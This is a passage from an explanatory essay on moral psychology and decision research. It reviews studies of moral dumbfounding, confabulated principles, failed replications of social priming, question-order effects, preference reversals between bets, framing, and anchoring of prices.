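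Royzman and colleagues probably undercount dumbfounded people, because they exclude anyone who accepts a reason when offered one, and some of those people must have had no reason beforehand. McHugh and colleagues probably overcount them, because a person can be counted as dumbfounded for writing a careless answer or for applying a sincere principle unevenly, as most people do. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, found that many participants' judgments were sensitive to how likely harm was, which would be surprising if reasons played no part.

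But even if Royzman and colleagues are completely right, Haidt's main claim would still hold. They accept that people who see an act as wrong may quickly infer that it must be harmful. If the students did this, they first judged the act wrong and then came to sincerely believe that Julie and Mark would suffer, which gave them a reason for their judgment.

### Principles people use and principles they can state

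A story about one act can't reveal much about which principle a person is using. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, compared pairs of stories that differed in a single respect. In one of them, a runaway boxcar is heading for five people, and Evan pulls a lever that drops a man from a footbridge into its path, which slows it and saves the five. The other stories in its pairs change one thing about what Evan does:

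- Jeff could pull a lever to stop the man from falling, but lets him fall.
- Frank pushes the man off with his own hands.
- Dennis diverts the boxcar onto a side track. The lever he pulls also drops the man in front of it there, but Dennis doesn't need the man to be hit in order to save the five.

Judging Evan more harshly than Jeff fits what Cushman and colleagues call the action principle, that harmful acts are worse than harmful omissions. Judging Frank more harshly than Evan fits the contact principle, that it is worse to harm someone by touching them. Judging Evan more harshly than Dennis fits the intention principle, that harm used as a means is worse than harm foreseen as a side effect. Philosophers call this last principle the doctrine of double effect.

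The 332 participants rated each act on a scale from forbidden to obligatory. Each principle had six pairs of stories, and average ratings differed in the predicted direction in all 18 pairs. The difference was statistically significant in 17. Participants then explained why they had rated the two stories in a pair differently, with both stories shown side by side. They did this for up to five pairs in which their own ratings had followed one of the principles.

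| What the explanations contained | Action | Contact | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A difference that could account for the ratings | 81% | 60% | 32% |
| A principle that did not fit the ratings | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Uncertainty about how to explain them | 5% | 4% | 22% |
| Denial that the cases differed morally | 2% | 13% | 17% |
| A claimed slip, or facts not in the story | 10% | 32% | 29% |

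(An explanation could fall into more than one row.)

These results suggest that people can state the principles behind some of their moral judgments but not others. The same people, doing the same task, could usually cite the action principle but usually not the intention principle. Some said they must have clicked the wrong button, and a few surely had. But people gave this explanation nearly twice as often for contact and intention pairs as for action pairs, even as a share of all pairs judged. Random slips should have been equally common for all three, so at least some of these explanations were probably confabulation.

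In four of the six intention pairs, the average ratings differed by 0.3 points or less on a seven-point scale, so some participants probably rated one story higher by chance and may have had no reason to give. But the gap between the principles remained when Cushman and colleagues allowed for the size of the difference.

The 81% is less informative than the 32% because a participant comparing the two stories could notice that Evan acts and Jeff doesn't, and cite that difference even if she hadn't considered it while judging. Cushman and colleagues accept this, and say their method is better at ruling out conscious reasoning than at proving it. They suspect that something similar happened with the contact principle, and that people worked out that touching had influenced them, then decided that it shouldn't have. One participant admitted having seen pulling a line as more passive than pushing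 a man, but said "that view is hard to justify now".

### Philosophers and the order of cases

Professional philosophers should be better at giving their real reasons, since many of them teach these dilemmas. They can name principles that match their judgments. *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* describes a study of 273 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, in which consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, were more willing than others to sacrifice one person to save several. But this doesn't show that they reached their judgments by applying the principle.

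In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman varied the order in which people read moral cases. People who first consider pushing a man to his death tend to judge diverting a trolley more harshly than people who consider the trolley first. The order affected philosophers' judgments about as much as those of other academics and of people outside universities. The philosophers then said whether they accepted general principles such as the doctrine of double effect, and the order of the cases substantially influenced those answers too. An order that led philosophers to judge the two kinds of case alike also made them less likely to endorse a principle that distinguishes between the two kinds.

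A philosopher in this study could give a clear, relevant reason for her verdicts, but she might have given a different one if the pages had been in another order. It was sensible of her to want her principle to fit her judgments, but she may have been wrong to think that the principle had produced them. In a second study, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some philosophers wait and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case. This did not reduce the order effects, and philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion were no less affected. Both studies compare groups, however, so many individual philosophers' views may not have changed at all.

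### Three conclusions to keep apart

Suppose Ruth thinks a doctor may give a dying man enough morphine to relieve his pain, knowing it could shorten his life, but may not give him the same dose to kill him. Her sister asks what the difference is, and Ruth can't say what caused her to judge the two cases differently. Her sister might conclude that the judgment has no good reason behind it, or that it doesn't express anything Ruth really values.

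Neither conclusion follows. Philosophers have argued at length for and against the doctrine of double effect, and the quality of their arguments doesn't depend on whether Ruth has heard of them. Most people can tell that a sentence in their own language is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks. People can also state the cause of a judgment without having a good reason for it, as the participants who identified the contact principle and then rejected it show.

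We need other evidence to tell whether the judgment expresses Ruth's values. If she makes the same distinction in new cases, and would refuse to help with the second injection even if she had to give something up to do so, then she seems to care about the distinction, even if she can't explain it. The most direct test of what she values on reflection is to explain the principle to her and ask whether she stands by it. She might recognise it as what she had meant all along, or she might be embarrassed by it, as some people were about contact. Her judgment looks like a poor guide to what she values only if she is embarrassed.

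Ruth may also value something slightly different. Cushman and Young (2011) found that the distinctions between acts and omissions and between means and side effects also affect people's nonmoral judgments, and that their effect on moral judgments appears to come through these nonmoral ones. Ruth might object to people causing death on purpose, and see the second doctor as doing that more clearly than the first, without having any special view about means and side effects.

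### Can invented reasons be useful?

In *Rationalization is rational* (2020), Cushman offers an explanation for why people would believe reasons they found only afterwards. He defines rationalization as acting first and then inventing the beliefs and desires that would have made the act rational. People often then adopt these beliefs and desires. He argues that this is useful because instincts, habits and social norms contain information that people have never put into words, and they can extract it by working out what would justify their behaviour.

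Suppose Ruth never smokes near her sister's baby out of unthinking habit, because her mother never smoked near babies. When someone asks why, she says that smoke is bad for a baby's lungs. That isn't what caused her behaviour, but it is true, and once she believes it she can apply it where the habit gives no guidance, for example by not smoking in the car an hour before the baby gets in. Her answer may therefore predict her future motives well, even though it misreported her past ones. Cushman connects this process with reflective equilibrium, the method by which philosophers adjust principles and judgments until they fit together.

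Several critics replied in commentaries published with the article. Jake Quilty-Dunn argued that people often rationalize to protect their image of themselves as competent and moral, which gives them little reason to find the truth. Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer doubted that rationalization is common. They argued that it occurs mainly in choices between similar options, and that people usually reason before they decide.

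The benefit Cushman describes also depends on whether the habit contained anything worth learning. A landlord who feels uneasy about foreign tenants and decides that they must be unreliable has also drawn a belief from his feelings, and he will now apply it to people he has never met. The process feels much the same to him as to Ruth. Both could check their reasons, Ruth by asking a doctor about smoke and the landlord by looking at who has paid the rent.

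## Can priming change the values people express?

If quick feelings drive moral judgments, as Haidt claims, then an unrelated feeling should be able to change them. A foul smell in the room might make Ruth judge her neighbour more harshly, though she would explain her judgment by what he did to his dog. Psychologists call it *priming* when a cue influences a person's later judgment or act without the person recognising it. In the 1990s and 2000s they reported hundreds of cases, some of which seemed to show that a few words or a picture of a flag could change what people said they believed. Other researchers have since repeated many of the best-known experiments and found no effect.

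### One word for several claims

People recognise the word "doctor" faster if they have just read "nurse" than if they have just read "cat". The usual explanation is spreading activation, which means that related words are closely linked in memory, so reading one partly activates the other. Researchers can measure this effect many times in each person, and it is dependable. The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack, who writes the blog Replication Index, distinguishes it from the results of studies that give each person one subtle cue and measure the response once, which are much harder to replicate. Nisbett and Wilson found an effect similar to word priming when students who had memorised "ocean" and "moon" named Tide more often. The word pair affected which brand came to mind, but nothing suggests that it changed which brand the students liked.

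A bolder claim is that cues change behavior. On one account, thinking about a type of person brings to mind the traits associated with that type, and thinking about a trait makes people more likely to show it. For example, reading words about old age would bring slowness to mind, which would make the reader walk more slowly. On another account, the cue activates a goal, so a word such as "win" makes people try harder if they already want to do well.

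The claim about smells assumes that someone disgusted by a smell mistakes the feeling for a reaction to whatever she is judging.

A reminder might also lead people to give more weight to a value they already hold. If Ruth has just read about asthma, she may give traffic more weight when comparing two flats, even though she cares no more about her lungs than she did yesterday. This possibility should concern interviewers most, because any question about health also reminds people of health.

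### Old age, money and flags

In *Automaticity of Social Behavior* (1996), Bargh, Chen and Burrows asked 30 students to rearrange scrambled sentences. For half of them, the sentences contained words associated with old age, such as "Florida". As each student left, someone in the corridor secretly timed the walk with a stopwatch. Those who had read the words about old age took about 8.3 seconds to cover just under ten metres, a second longer than the others. Repeating the experiment with another 30 students gave nearly the same result.

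Psychologists often express such a difference as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. By convention, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The two effects on walking were 1.04 and 0.79.

In *Behavioral Priming* (2012), Doyen, Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with 120 Belgian students, using infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch. Students who had read the words about old age took 6.27 seconds and the others took 6.39, a difference well within chance. In a second experiment, the researchers told some experimenters to expect primed students to walk slowly and others to expect them to walk fast. Among the 25 students whose experimenters expected slowness, primed students walked more slowly (6.95 seconds compared with 6.52). Among the other 25, the sensors recorded no difference, but the experimenters,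 who expected speed, recorded faster times for primed students on their own stopwatches.

Experimenters' expectations can affect both how people walk and how the experimenters time them. But Bargh replied that the people who ran and timed his original study hadn't known which words each student had read. If he was right, their expectations can't explain his result.

Schimmack points out in Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) that a Dutch team led by Ap Dijksterhuis had already found weaker, non-significant effects of 0.25 and 0.29 in 1998. The team treated these results as a puzzle about its procedure and concentrated on a different finding. A 2011 study by N. Wyer did find clear slowing, with a *d* of 0.70. When Schimmack pooled 15 tests of words about old age and corrected for selective publication, he estimated an average effect of 0.42, with a margin of error from −0.01 to 0.71.

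If the true effect were 0.42, each of Bargh's groups of 30 would have had about a 20% chance of producing a significant result, and the chance of two in a row would have been about 4%. But a study of 120 people would also miss an effect of that size more than a third of the time. The Belgian result is therefore strong evidence against an effect as large as the original, but much weaker evidence against any effect at all.

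Some studies of money and flags measured opinions, which are better evidence of people's values than how fast they walk. In 2013, Caruso and colleagues reported that people who had seen a faint picture of banknotes behind a page of instructions were more willing to defend the existing social system. In 2011, Carter and colleagues reported that Americans gave more conservative answers after looking at photographs that happened to contain the American flag. The Many Labs project, which repeated 13 effects with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples, tested both claims in 2014 and found almost no effect in either case.

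Other work on money has also held up poorly. A widely cited 2006 experiment found that students worked on a puzzle for longer before asking for help if they had received subtle reminders of money. Scientific American's *What's Next for Psychology's Embattled Field of Social Priming* reports that a careful repeat of the experiment failed. A 2019 meta-analysis by Lodder and colleagues, which pooled the results of earlier studies, put the average effect of money cues at 0.31. Among preregistered studies, in which researchers commit to a plan before collecting data, the average was 0.01.

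### Disgust and cleanliness

In 2005, Thalia Wheatley and Haidt hypnotised a few dozen highly suggestible people and told them to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read a particular ordinary word, such as "often". Participants then judged short stories about wrongdoing more harshly when the stories contained their word. Some even condemned a student called Dan, who had only chosen discussion topics that would interest both professors and students. One explained that Dan seemed to be "up to something". This appears to be confabulation, because the experimenters knew that the feeling had come from the hypnosis.

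Schnall, Haidt and colleagues tried to produce disgust without hypnosis in 2008. In one experiment, 127 people answered moral questions near a bin, which the researchers had treated with stink spray for some of them. In others, participants sat at a filthy desk, recalled a disgusting experience or watched a disgusting film clip. The smell made judgments harsher, but the other methods did so only for people who said they paid close attention to their bodily sensations. Another team repeated the memory experiment with more than a thousand students and found no effect, even among those who said they paid such attention.

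In 2015, Landy and Goodwin pooled 50 published and unpublished studies of incidental disgust and found an average effect of 0.11. The estimate fell to −0.01 after they corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor positive results. Smells and tastes had produced stronger effects than other methods, and Schnall and her colleagues replied that the analysis had confirmed most of their findings. Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz had reported in 2011 that a bitter drink made moral judgments harsher in a study of 57 people. Ghelfi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 with 1,137 people in 11 samples and found a difference close to zero.

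If disgust makes people judge more harshly, cleanliness might make them more lenient. Schnall, Benton and Harvey reported in 2008 that it did, both for people who had unscrambled sentences about cleanliness and for people who had washed their hands after a disgusting film. Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan repeated both experiments in 2014 with the original materials and found no effect. Schnall objected that too many of the new participants had chosen the most severe ratings, which left little room for a difference between the groups. Johnson and colleagues replied that their data did not support her objection.

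| Cue and reported effect | People in original | Original *d* | People in repeat | Repeat *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words about old age, slower walking | 30 and 30 | 1.04 and 0.79 | 120 | −0.07 |
| Banknotes, more defence of the social system | 30 | 0.80 | several thousand | −0.02 |
| American flag, more conservative answers | fewer than 100 | 0.50 | several thousand | 0.03 |
| Words about cleanliness, milder moral judgments | 40 | 0.60 | 208 | 0.01 |
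| Hand-washing, milder moral judgments | 43 | 0.85 | 126 | −0.01 |

(A minus sign means that the small difference in the repeat ran the wrong way. The −0.07 comes from the average times and their spread in the Belgian experiment.)

Much of Haidt's theory is unaffected by these failures. They concern disgust from an irrelevant source, whereas someone who recoils from what Julie and Mark did is disgusted by the act itself. But the failures remove the most vivid evidence that an unrelated feeling can decide a moral judgment.

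### The average of a whole literature

Defenders of priming argue that a few famous failures shouldn't outweigh hundreds of successes. *From Primed Concepts to Action* (Weingarten, Chen and colleagues, 2016) pooled 352 effects from 133 studies in which people came across words linked to an action or a goal. The average effect on behaviour was about a third of a standard deviation. *Priming Behavior* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2023) added cues such as money, religion and flags, and found an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations across 351 studies. It concluded that priming is real and not just a product of publication bias.

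Dai and colleagues' average is less certain after their corrections for publication bias. Published reports had an average effect of 0.39 and unpublished ones 0.26, which suggests that journals preferred larger effects. Small studies also reported larger effects than big ones, and two methods of adjusting for this lowered the average to 0.29 and 0.15. Dai and colleagues also estimated the average on the assumption that researchers had withheld most non-significant results. The estimate was 0.27 if journals favored significant results in either direction, but 0.03 if they favored only those in the predicted direction.

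Dai and colleagues prefer the first assumption because their data include negative effects. Journals did sometimes publish reversed effects, as when the Dutch students walked faster after thinking about a particular old woman. But a researcher who expects flags to make people more conservative and finds the opposite would find that result harder to write up, so the truth probably lies between the two assumptions. The range from 0.03 to 0.27 includes both a useful effect and practically none.

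The average effect in the preregistered studies was 0.02. This average came from only 13 effects, and its margin of error ran from −0.20 to 0.24, so Dai and colleagues reasonably call the result indecisive. They also suggest that researchers who repeat experiments can make choices that favour failure, and that failed replications may now be easier to publish than successful ones.

Schimmack objects in *Priming* (Replication Index, 2026) that an average can be positive even if many of the underlying effects don't exist, and that the analysis does not identify any one procedure that reliably works. He also notes that 84% of the effects came from cues people could plainly see, and only 38% came from studies that questioned participants carefully about what they had noticed. Some of the average may therefore reflect ordinary reminders, or participants guessing what the researcher wanted. Schimmack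 is a committed critic, and says two journals were not interested in his critique, but his figures here come from Dai and colleagues' published tables.

Counting close repeats, which follow the original procedure as exactly as possible, avoids some of these problems. Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, found 70 such repeats, covering 49 findings. The original studies averaged 63 participants and the repeats averaged 434. Only 12 of the repeats produced a significant effect in the original direction, and all 12 had at least one of the original researchers on the team.

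| Who repeated the study | Attempts | Successes | Average *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A team with an original author | 18 | 12 | 0.40 |
| An independent team | 52 | 0 | 0.002 |

Original researchers may know how to carry out a delicate procedure, but they may also have more freedom, and more reason, to find the same result again. Preregistration limits that freedom, and only one of the 27 preregistered repeats succeeded, compared with 11 of the other 43. The repeated findings weren't a random sample, since people tend to repeat studies that are famous or that they already doubt.

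### The defence from context

A cue can only activate an association that a person has. Bargh argued that Belgian students might not link old age with slowness as Americans do, and that the Belgian experiment had used so many words about old age that students might have noticed the theme. Some did seem to notice it, since they later picked a picture of an old person more often than chance would predict, but almost none of them saw a connection with how they had walked. Doyen and colleagues had also surveyed 80 people about which words Belgians associated with old age. According to Replication Index, Bargh had never checked whether his own students associated old age with walking slowly.

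The meaning of a cue can change with time as well as place. Carter and colleagues suggested in 2020 that the effect of the American flag had been real and had since declined. This is quite possible, since American politics had changed so much since their first studies. But the results would also show a decline if the early findings were due to chance.

The results from independent teams are hard to reconcile with the defence that priming depends on context. If priming worked in some settings and failed in others, some of the 52 attempts should have used a setting where it works, and the results should have varied more than expected by chance. Mac Giolla and colleagues found almost no such variation. More than 160 researchers took part in these attempts, so a lack of skill is also unlikely to explain the results.

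Daniel Kahneman, who had featured priming prominently in his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, urged its leading researchers in 2012 to settle the matter by running rigorous replications themselves. According to Replication Index, that collaboration never happened. When a journalist asked Bargh why he didn't run the walking study again, he said, "I don't think anyone would believe me." A preregistered experiment observed by an outside team would have removed much of the reason for doubt.

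### Reminders of values people already hold

In one of six studies of values and choices published in 2002, Bas Verplanken and Rob Holland reminded some participants of environmental values and then asked everyone to choose between television sets. The reminder led people to pay more attention to environmental information and give it more weight, but only if the environment was already central to how they saw themselves.

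Suppose Ruth is choosing between the two flats whose values were 0.36 and 0.45 when she gave size a weight of 0.8, the kitchen 0.2 and traffic −0.5. She is leaning towards flat B, the smaller one. On the way to the second viewing, she sees a friend's cramped living room, and for the next hour she gives size a weight of 1.0.

Flat A: (1.0 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.2) − (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.54

Flat B: (1.0 × 0.4) + (0.2 × 0.9) − (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.53

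She now leans very slightly towards A. Her friend's living room didn't give her a new value, and she could truthfully say that she chose A for its size. If flat B had started further ahead, the same reminder wouldn't have changed her choice.

The meta-analyses offer some support for the idea that a cue's effect depends on what people already want. Weingarten and colleagues found larger effects when the cue concerned something participants valued. Dai and colleagues found that cues naming an action or goal lost their usual effect when experimenters had made that action less attractive. However, 89% of the studies Dai and colleagues examined had not varied the action's attractiveness, so this second result depends on a small part of the literature.

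Verplanken and Holland's finding also calls for caution because they claimed that a reminder affects one kind of person and not another. Researchers need far more participants to establish such a difference than to detect a simple effect. Schimmack makes this objection in Replication Index's *Individual Differences Do Not Salvage The Priming Train Wreck* (2026) to people who say that priming works only for certain personalities. One of the studies those people cite had about 67 participants in the relevant analysis. The television study is more believable than the walking studies because it requires only that people think about what they have just heard, but it still needs a large independent replication.

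### Earlier questions and sunny days

Question order can affect answers in ordinary surveys, where primes such as images of banknotes are rare. In 2003, the Pew Research Center asked Americans whether gay and lesbian couples should be able to enter legal agreements giving them the same rights as married couples. Support was 37% when the question did not come right after one about gay marriage, and 45% when it did.

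The eight-point difference may not be priming in the strict sense. The earlier question gave people a comparison, so someone who had just opposed gay marriage may have seen legal agreements as a fair compromise. She could probably explain this if asked.

Order effects have also replicated better than the effects of hidden cues. The Many Labs project repeated a classic experiment on question order and found the effect again, in the same samples in which flags and banknotes had no effect. In 2014, Zheng Wang and colleagues examined 70 national surveys in which people had answered two related questions in one order or the other. The order shifted answers in a regular pattern that hardly changed the share of people who gave the same answer to both questions.

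But some famous order effects have turned out to be smaller than they first seemed. In 1988, Strack, Martin and Schwarz reported that students' happiness with life had almost no correlation with how often they went on dates (−0.12) when the question about life came first, but a correlation of 0.66 when the question about dating came first. This suggested that students judged their whole lives by whatever they had just been thinking about. When Schimmack and Oishi pooled studies of this kind in 2005, however, they found that order usually made only a small difference.

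Research on the weather has a similar history. In a 1983 study of 84 people, Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore reported that those they telephoned on rainy days were less satisfied with their lives than those they telephoned on sunny days. The difference disappeared if the interviewer first asked about the weather, presumably because people then realised why they felt gloomy and discounted the feeling. In 2013, Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless looked for the same effect in the answers of more than a million Americans. Most kinds of weather had no detectable relation to life satisfaction, and the few relations they found were tiny.

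### How large an effect would have to be

If expressed values were arbitrary, people's answers would depend mainly on whatever cue came first and very little on who was answering. Even the uncorrected average effect in the priming literature, a *d* of 0.37, is far too small for that. If a cue had no effect, a randomly chosen person who saw it would have a 50% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen person who didn't. Assuming scores follow a bell curve, that chance rises to 60% with a *d* of 0.37, and to 53% with 0.11, Landy and Goodwin's uncorrected figure for disgust.

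Another way to judge the size of the effect is by how much of the variation in people's answers the cue explains. For two groups of equal size, the share is *d*² ÷ (*d*² + 4), which comes to about 3% for an effect of 0.37 and 0.3% for an effect of 0.11. The remaining 97% or more includes careless answers, passing moods and different readings of the question, as well as settled values. A weak priming effect shows that cues don't determine what people say, but showing that their values are stable requires asking the same people again.

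An average can also hide larger effects on some individuals. In the Pew survey, the order of the questions changed the answers of at least eight people in every hundred, and possibly more, if some moved in the opposite direction. Eight points would be enough to reverse a close referendum, so pollsters have good reason to vary the order of their questions, even though most respondents may have given the same answer either way.

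Small effects matter most to people who are nearly undecided, as Ruth was about the flats. A flag on the wall or rain on the window is unlikely to stop her caring about her health. There is stronger evidence that what a question says about the options affects people's answers than that its surroundings do. In the Many Labs samples, describing a choice in terms of losses rather than gains, or mentioning a high number before asking for an estimate, changed people's answers much more than showing them a flag or banknote did.

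## Do preferences exist before anyone asks about them?

If Ruth prefers a small flat to a large one, the small flat should come first whether she is asked to choose between them, name the highest rent she would pay for each, or score each out of ten. Researchers call this assumption *procedure invariance*. It should hold if Ruth already has a preference and each question is a fair way of finding out what it is. She may make occasional mistakes, but she shouldn't consistently favour one flat when choosing and the other when naming a price.

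In 1968 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic noticed that the prices people put on a gamble depended mostly on how much they could win, while their choices between gambles depended mostly on the odds. They realised that they could design pairs of bets where people would choose one but put a higher price on the other.

### Two bets of equal worth

In one pair, the safer bet offers a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1. The riskier bet offers an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50. A bet's expected value is what it would pay on average over many plays.

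Safer bet: (35/36 × 4) − (1/36 × 1) = $3.86

Riskier bet: (11/36 × 16) − (25/36 × 1.50) = $3.85

A sensible person offered a safer bet and a riskier one could prefer either, but she should put the higher price on the one she prefers. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, found that people often chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one.

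| Experiment | People | Price they named | Chose the safer bet, priced the other higher | Chose the riskier bet, priced the other higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173 | Selling, imaginary bets | 83% | 6% |
| 2 | 66 | Buying, imaginary bets | 51% | 27% |
| 3 | 14 | Selling, real bets | 56% | 11% |

(Each percentage is a share of the occasions on which people had chosen that bet.)

The third experiment gave people good reason to answer carefully. Each student named the lowest price at which he would sell a bet, and the experimenter then spun a roulette wheel to produce an offer. If the offer was at least as high as his price, he sold the bet for the amount offered, and otherwise he played it. Under these rules the best strategy is to name exactly what the bet is worth to you. If it is worth $4, asking for $5 would make you miss an offer of $4.50, and asking for $3 could force you to sell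 for $3.50.

Carelessness can't explain the results. Lichtenstein and Slovic considered a model in which everyone has a true preference but sometimes slips, with one probability when choosing and another when pricing. If *p* is the chance that a person truly prefers the safer bet, the model allows *p*(1 − *p*) to be calculated from people's answers. It can't exceed 0.25, its value when *p* is one half, but in the three experiments it came out as 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270. Even if *p* was one half and the excess was due to chance, the two kinds of reversal should have been equally common, but one was far more common than the other. People weren't indifferent between the bets either. In the first experiment they rated how strongly they preferred the bet they chose, and the ratings were as high when they later contradicted themselves as when they didn't.

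The economists Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, set out to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. They designed experiments to rule out explanations such as low stakes, indifference between the bets, and even distrust of the experimenters for being psychologists, but the reversals persisted. Real incentives seemed to make reversals more common, although later modelling has cast doubt on the measure behind that comparison. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, also found reversals among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, who presumably had more practice with bets than most students.

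### Why the price and the choice differ

Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win, which is already in dollars, and adjust it downwards for the odds and the possible loss. They usually adjust too little. This hardly affects the price of the safer bet, because someone who is almost certain to win $4 needs only a small adjustment, but it leaves the riskier bet overpriced. In the first experiment, people asked on average $3.56 more than the expected value for the riskier bets, and 7 cents less for the safer ones. When people choose between two bets, they don't need a starting point because they can compare the odds and prizes directly.

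A transcript of one of Lichtenstein and Slovic's interviews shows a student doing this with the pair of bets above, played for points instead of dollars (400 points for $4, and so on). He chose the safer bet all three times he saw the pair, but he priced it at 400 each time and the riskier bet at 500, then 650, then 550. He explained the 550 by saying that he had about a one-third chance of winning and that 550 was about a third. A third of 1,600 is 533, but the bet is worth only 385, because he had rounded the odds up and left out the possible loss. But when he explained his choice, he talked about little except the chance of losing, and said he would take the safer bet every time.

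This student could say quite accurately how he had reached each answer, but he had reached them in different ways. If we describe his answers using the weighted sum from the example of Ruth's flats, the scores stayed the same but the question changed the weights.

The second experiment, which used 49 pairs of bets, supports this explanation. The larger the riskier bet's prize was compared with the safer bet's, the more often people priced the riskier bet higher (a correlation of 0.55), but the relative size of the prizes was unrelated to which bet they chose (−0.03). The possible losses strongly predicted people's choices (0.82) but had no such effect on prices. Later eye-tracking research also suggests that people divide their attention between odds and amounts differently when pricing bets than when choosing between them.

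People may nonetheless have a preference between the bets. At the end of a half-hour interview, the student still said he would be happier playing the safer one, so perhaps he had a settled preference and a bad method of working out prices. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded more broadly that researchers should distrust what they infer about people's values from either kind of answer, because each depends on how people process the question. At the least, an economist who had only this student's prices would have ranked the bets in the wrong order.

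### Lives saved and lives lost

The wording of the options can also change which one people choose. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72% chose the first. A second group read the same options described in terms of deaths. Under the first programme 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme.

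The outcomes are the same in both versions. If the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have answered differently had they read the other version. That shift is much larger than the one question order produced in the Pew survey on gay couples, and the framing effect has replicated well. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point set by the wording, and that they avoid risks with gains but take risks to avoid losses.

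Some of the effect may come from how people read the sentences. "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400, and readers might take it to mean that at least 200 will survive, which would give them a good reason to choose that programme in this version but not in the other. Even without this ambiguity, people have little basis for choosing, because the certain outcome and the gamble have the same expected number of deaths, and few people have ever had to decide how much risk to take with other people's lives.

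Similar reversals occur when people judge options one at a time instead of together. *Coherent Arbitrariness*, by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, describes a study by Hsee and colleagues in which one political candidate would bring 1,000 jobs to the district, and another would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drunk driving. People who judged the candidates separately were more favourable to the first, but people who judged them side by side preferred the second. People can judge a drunk-driving conviction on its own, but most can't tell whether 5,000 jobs is a lot until they see another number. Ruth may have the same difficulty when someone asks how much she values "good air quality" without telling her what the air is like elsewhere.

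### Prices from a social security number

*Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003) is probably the best-known evidence that people make up what things are worth to them. Ariely and colleagues showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. The students first said whether they would buy each one at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then named the most they would pay. They had a real chance of having to buy one of the products at a price that depended on their answers.

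The arbitrary number, or *anchor*, had a large effect on how much students would pay. Those whose digits were in the highest fifth would pay an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the lowest fifth. The correlation between digits and prices ranged from 0.32 to 0.52 across the products. But over 95% of students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball, and the highly rated wine more than the ordinary one.

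Ariely and colleagues explain this combination by supposing that a buyer starts with a range of acceptable prices. She might be willing to pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for the ordinary wine and between $10 and $50 for the better one. If someone asks whether she would pay $25 for the ordinary bottle, her preferences don't determine the answer, and she says yes for some arbitrary reason. From then on she has to value the better bottle at more than $25 to be consistent. Her answers will look orderly, as if they came from fixed values, although the first one could easily have been different.

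To test whether experience would remove the effect, Ariely and colleagues played an unpleasant high-pitched sound to 132 people, then asked what payment they would need to hear it again. Those who had first considered hearing it for 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, and those who had considered 10 cents asked for about 40. Participants went on to price the sound nine times, and the researchers report that the influence of the first price they had considered didn't fade.

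People can be unsure even whether an experience is good or bad. The same researchers asked some students whether they would pay to hear a poetry reading, and others whether they would attend if someone paid them. When the students later learned that it was free, those who had been asked about paying were more willing to attend. In *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, the researchers warn that if people don't reliably know what they like, economists can't assume that voluntary trades make them better off.

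### How well anchoring has held up

The early anchoring results were unusually strong. With 55 students, each fifth contained only 11 people, so the difference between $16 and $56 is a rough estimate. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis repeated the procedure and reported very weak effects on the prices of common goods and none for lotteries, in a passage quoted in Collins's blog post *Replicating anchoring effects*. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) likewise describes earlier results on preferences as inconsistent, but the effects of anchors on estimates of fact as robust.

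Meta-analyses have found similar results. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* pooled 2,601 effects and found that answers after high and low anchors differed by about 0.83 standard deviations. This is more than twice the uncorrected average for priming, and it remained large after corrections for publication bias. But the average covers judgments of all kinds, and the effects were smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number or people had incentives to answer well. *Anchoring in economics*, which covers 53 studies of what people would pay or accept, found a moderate effect, smaller than the early studies had reported.

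The inconsistency may arise partly because people sometimes take the anchor as a hint. In a 1999 study by Chapman and Johnson, about a third of participants said they had thought the digits of their social security number were informative. An experiment in Amsterdam made this mistake almost impossible by having each of 316 people roll a ten-sided die twice to produce a price. They said whether they would sell a bottle of wine for that price, then named their own lowest price. Those who rolled high numbers asked for €6.07 on average and those who rolled low numbers €5.79, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

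Taking a hint about price is often sensible. However much Ruth likes a wine, she shouldn't pay $40 for it if the shop next door sells it for $15. To say what she would pay, she needs to estimate what it normally costs, and if she has no idea, she will use any clue. So the anchor may have changed her estimate of the shop price but not how much she likes the wine. This explanation works less well for the unpleasant sound, which has no shop price, though someone offered 50 cents to hear it might still take that as a fair rate.

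### Building a value from samples

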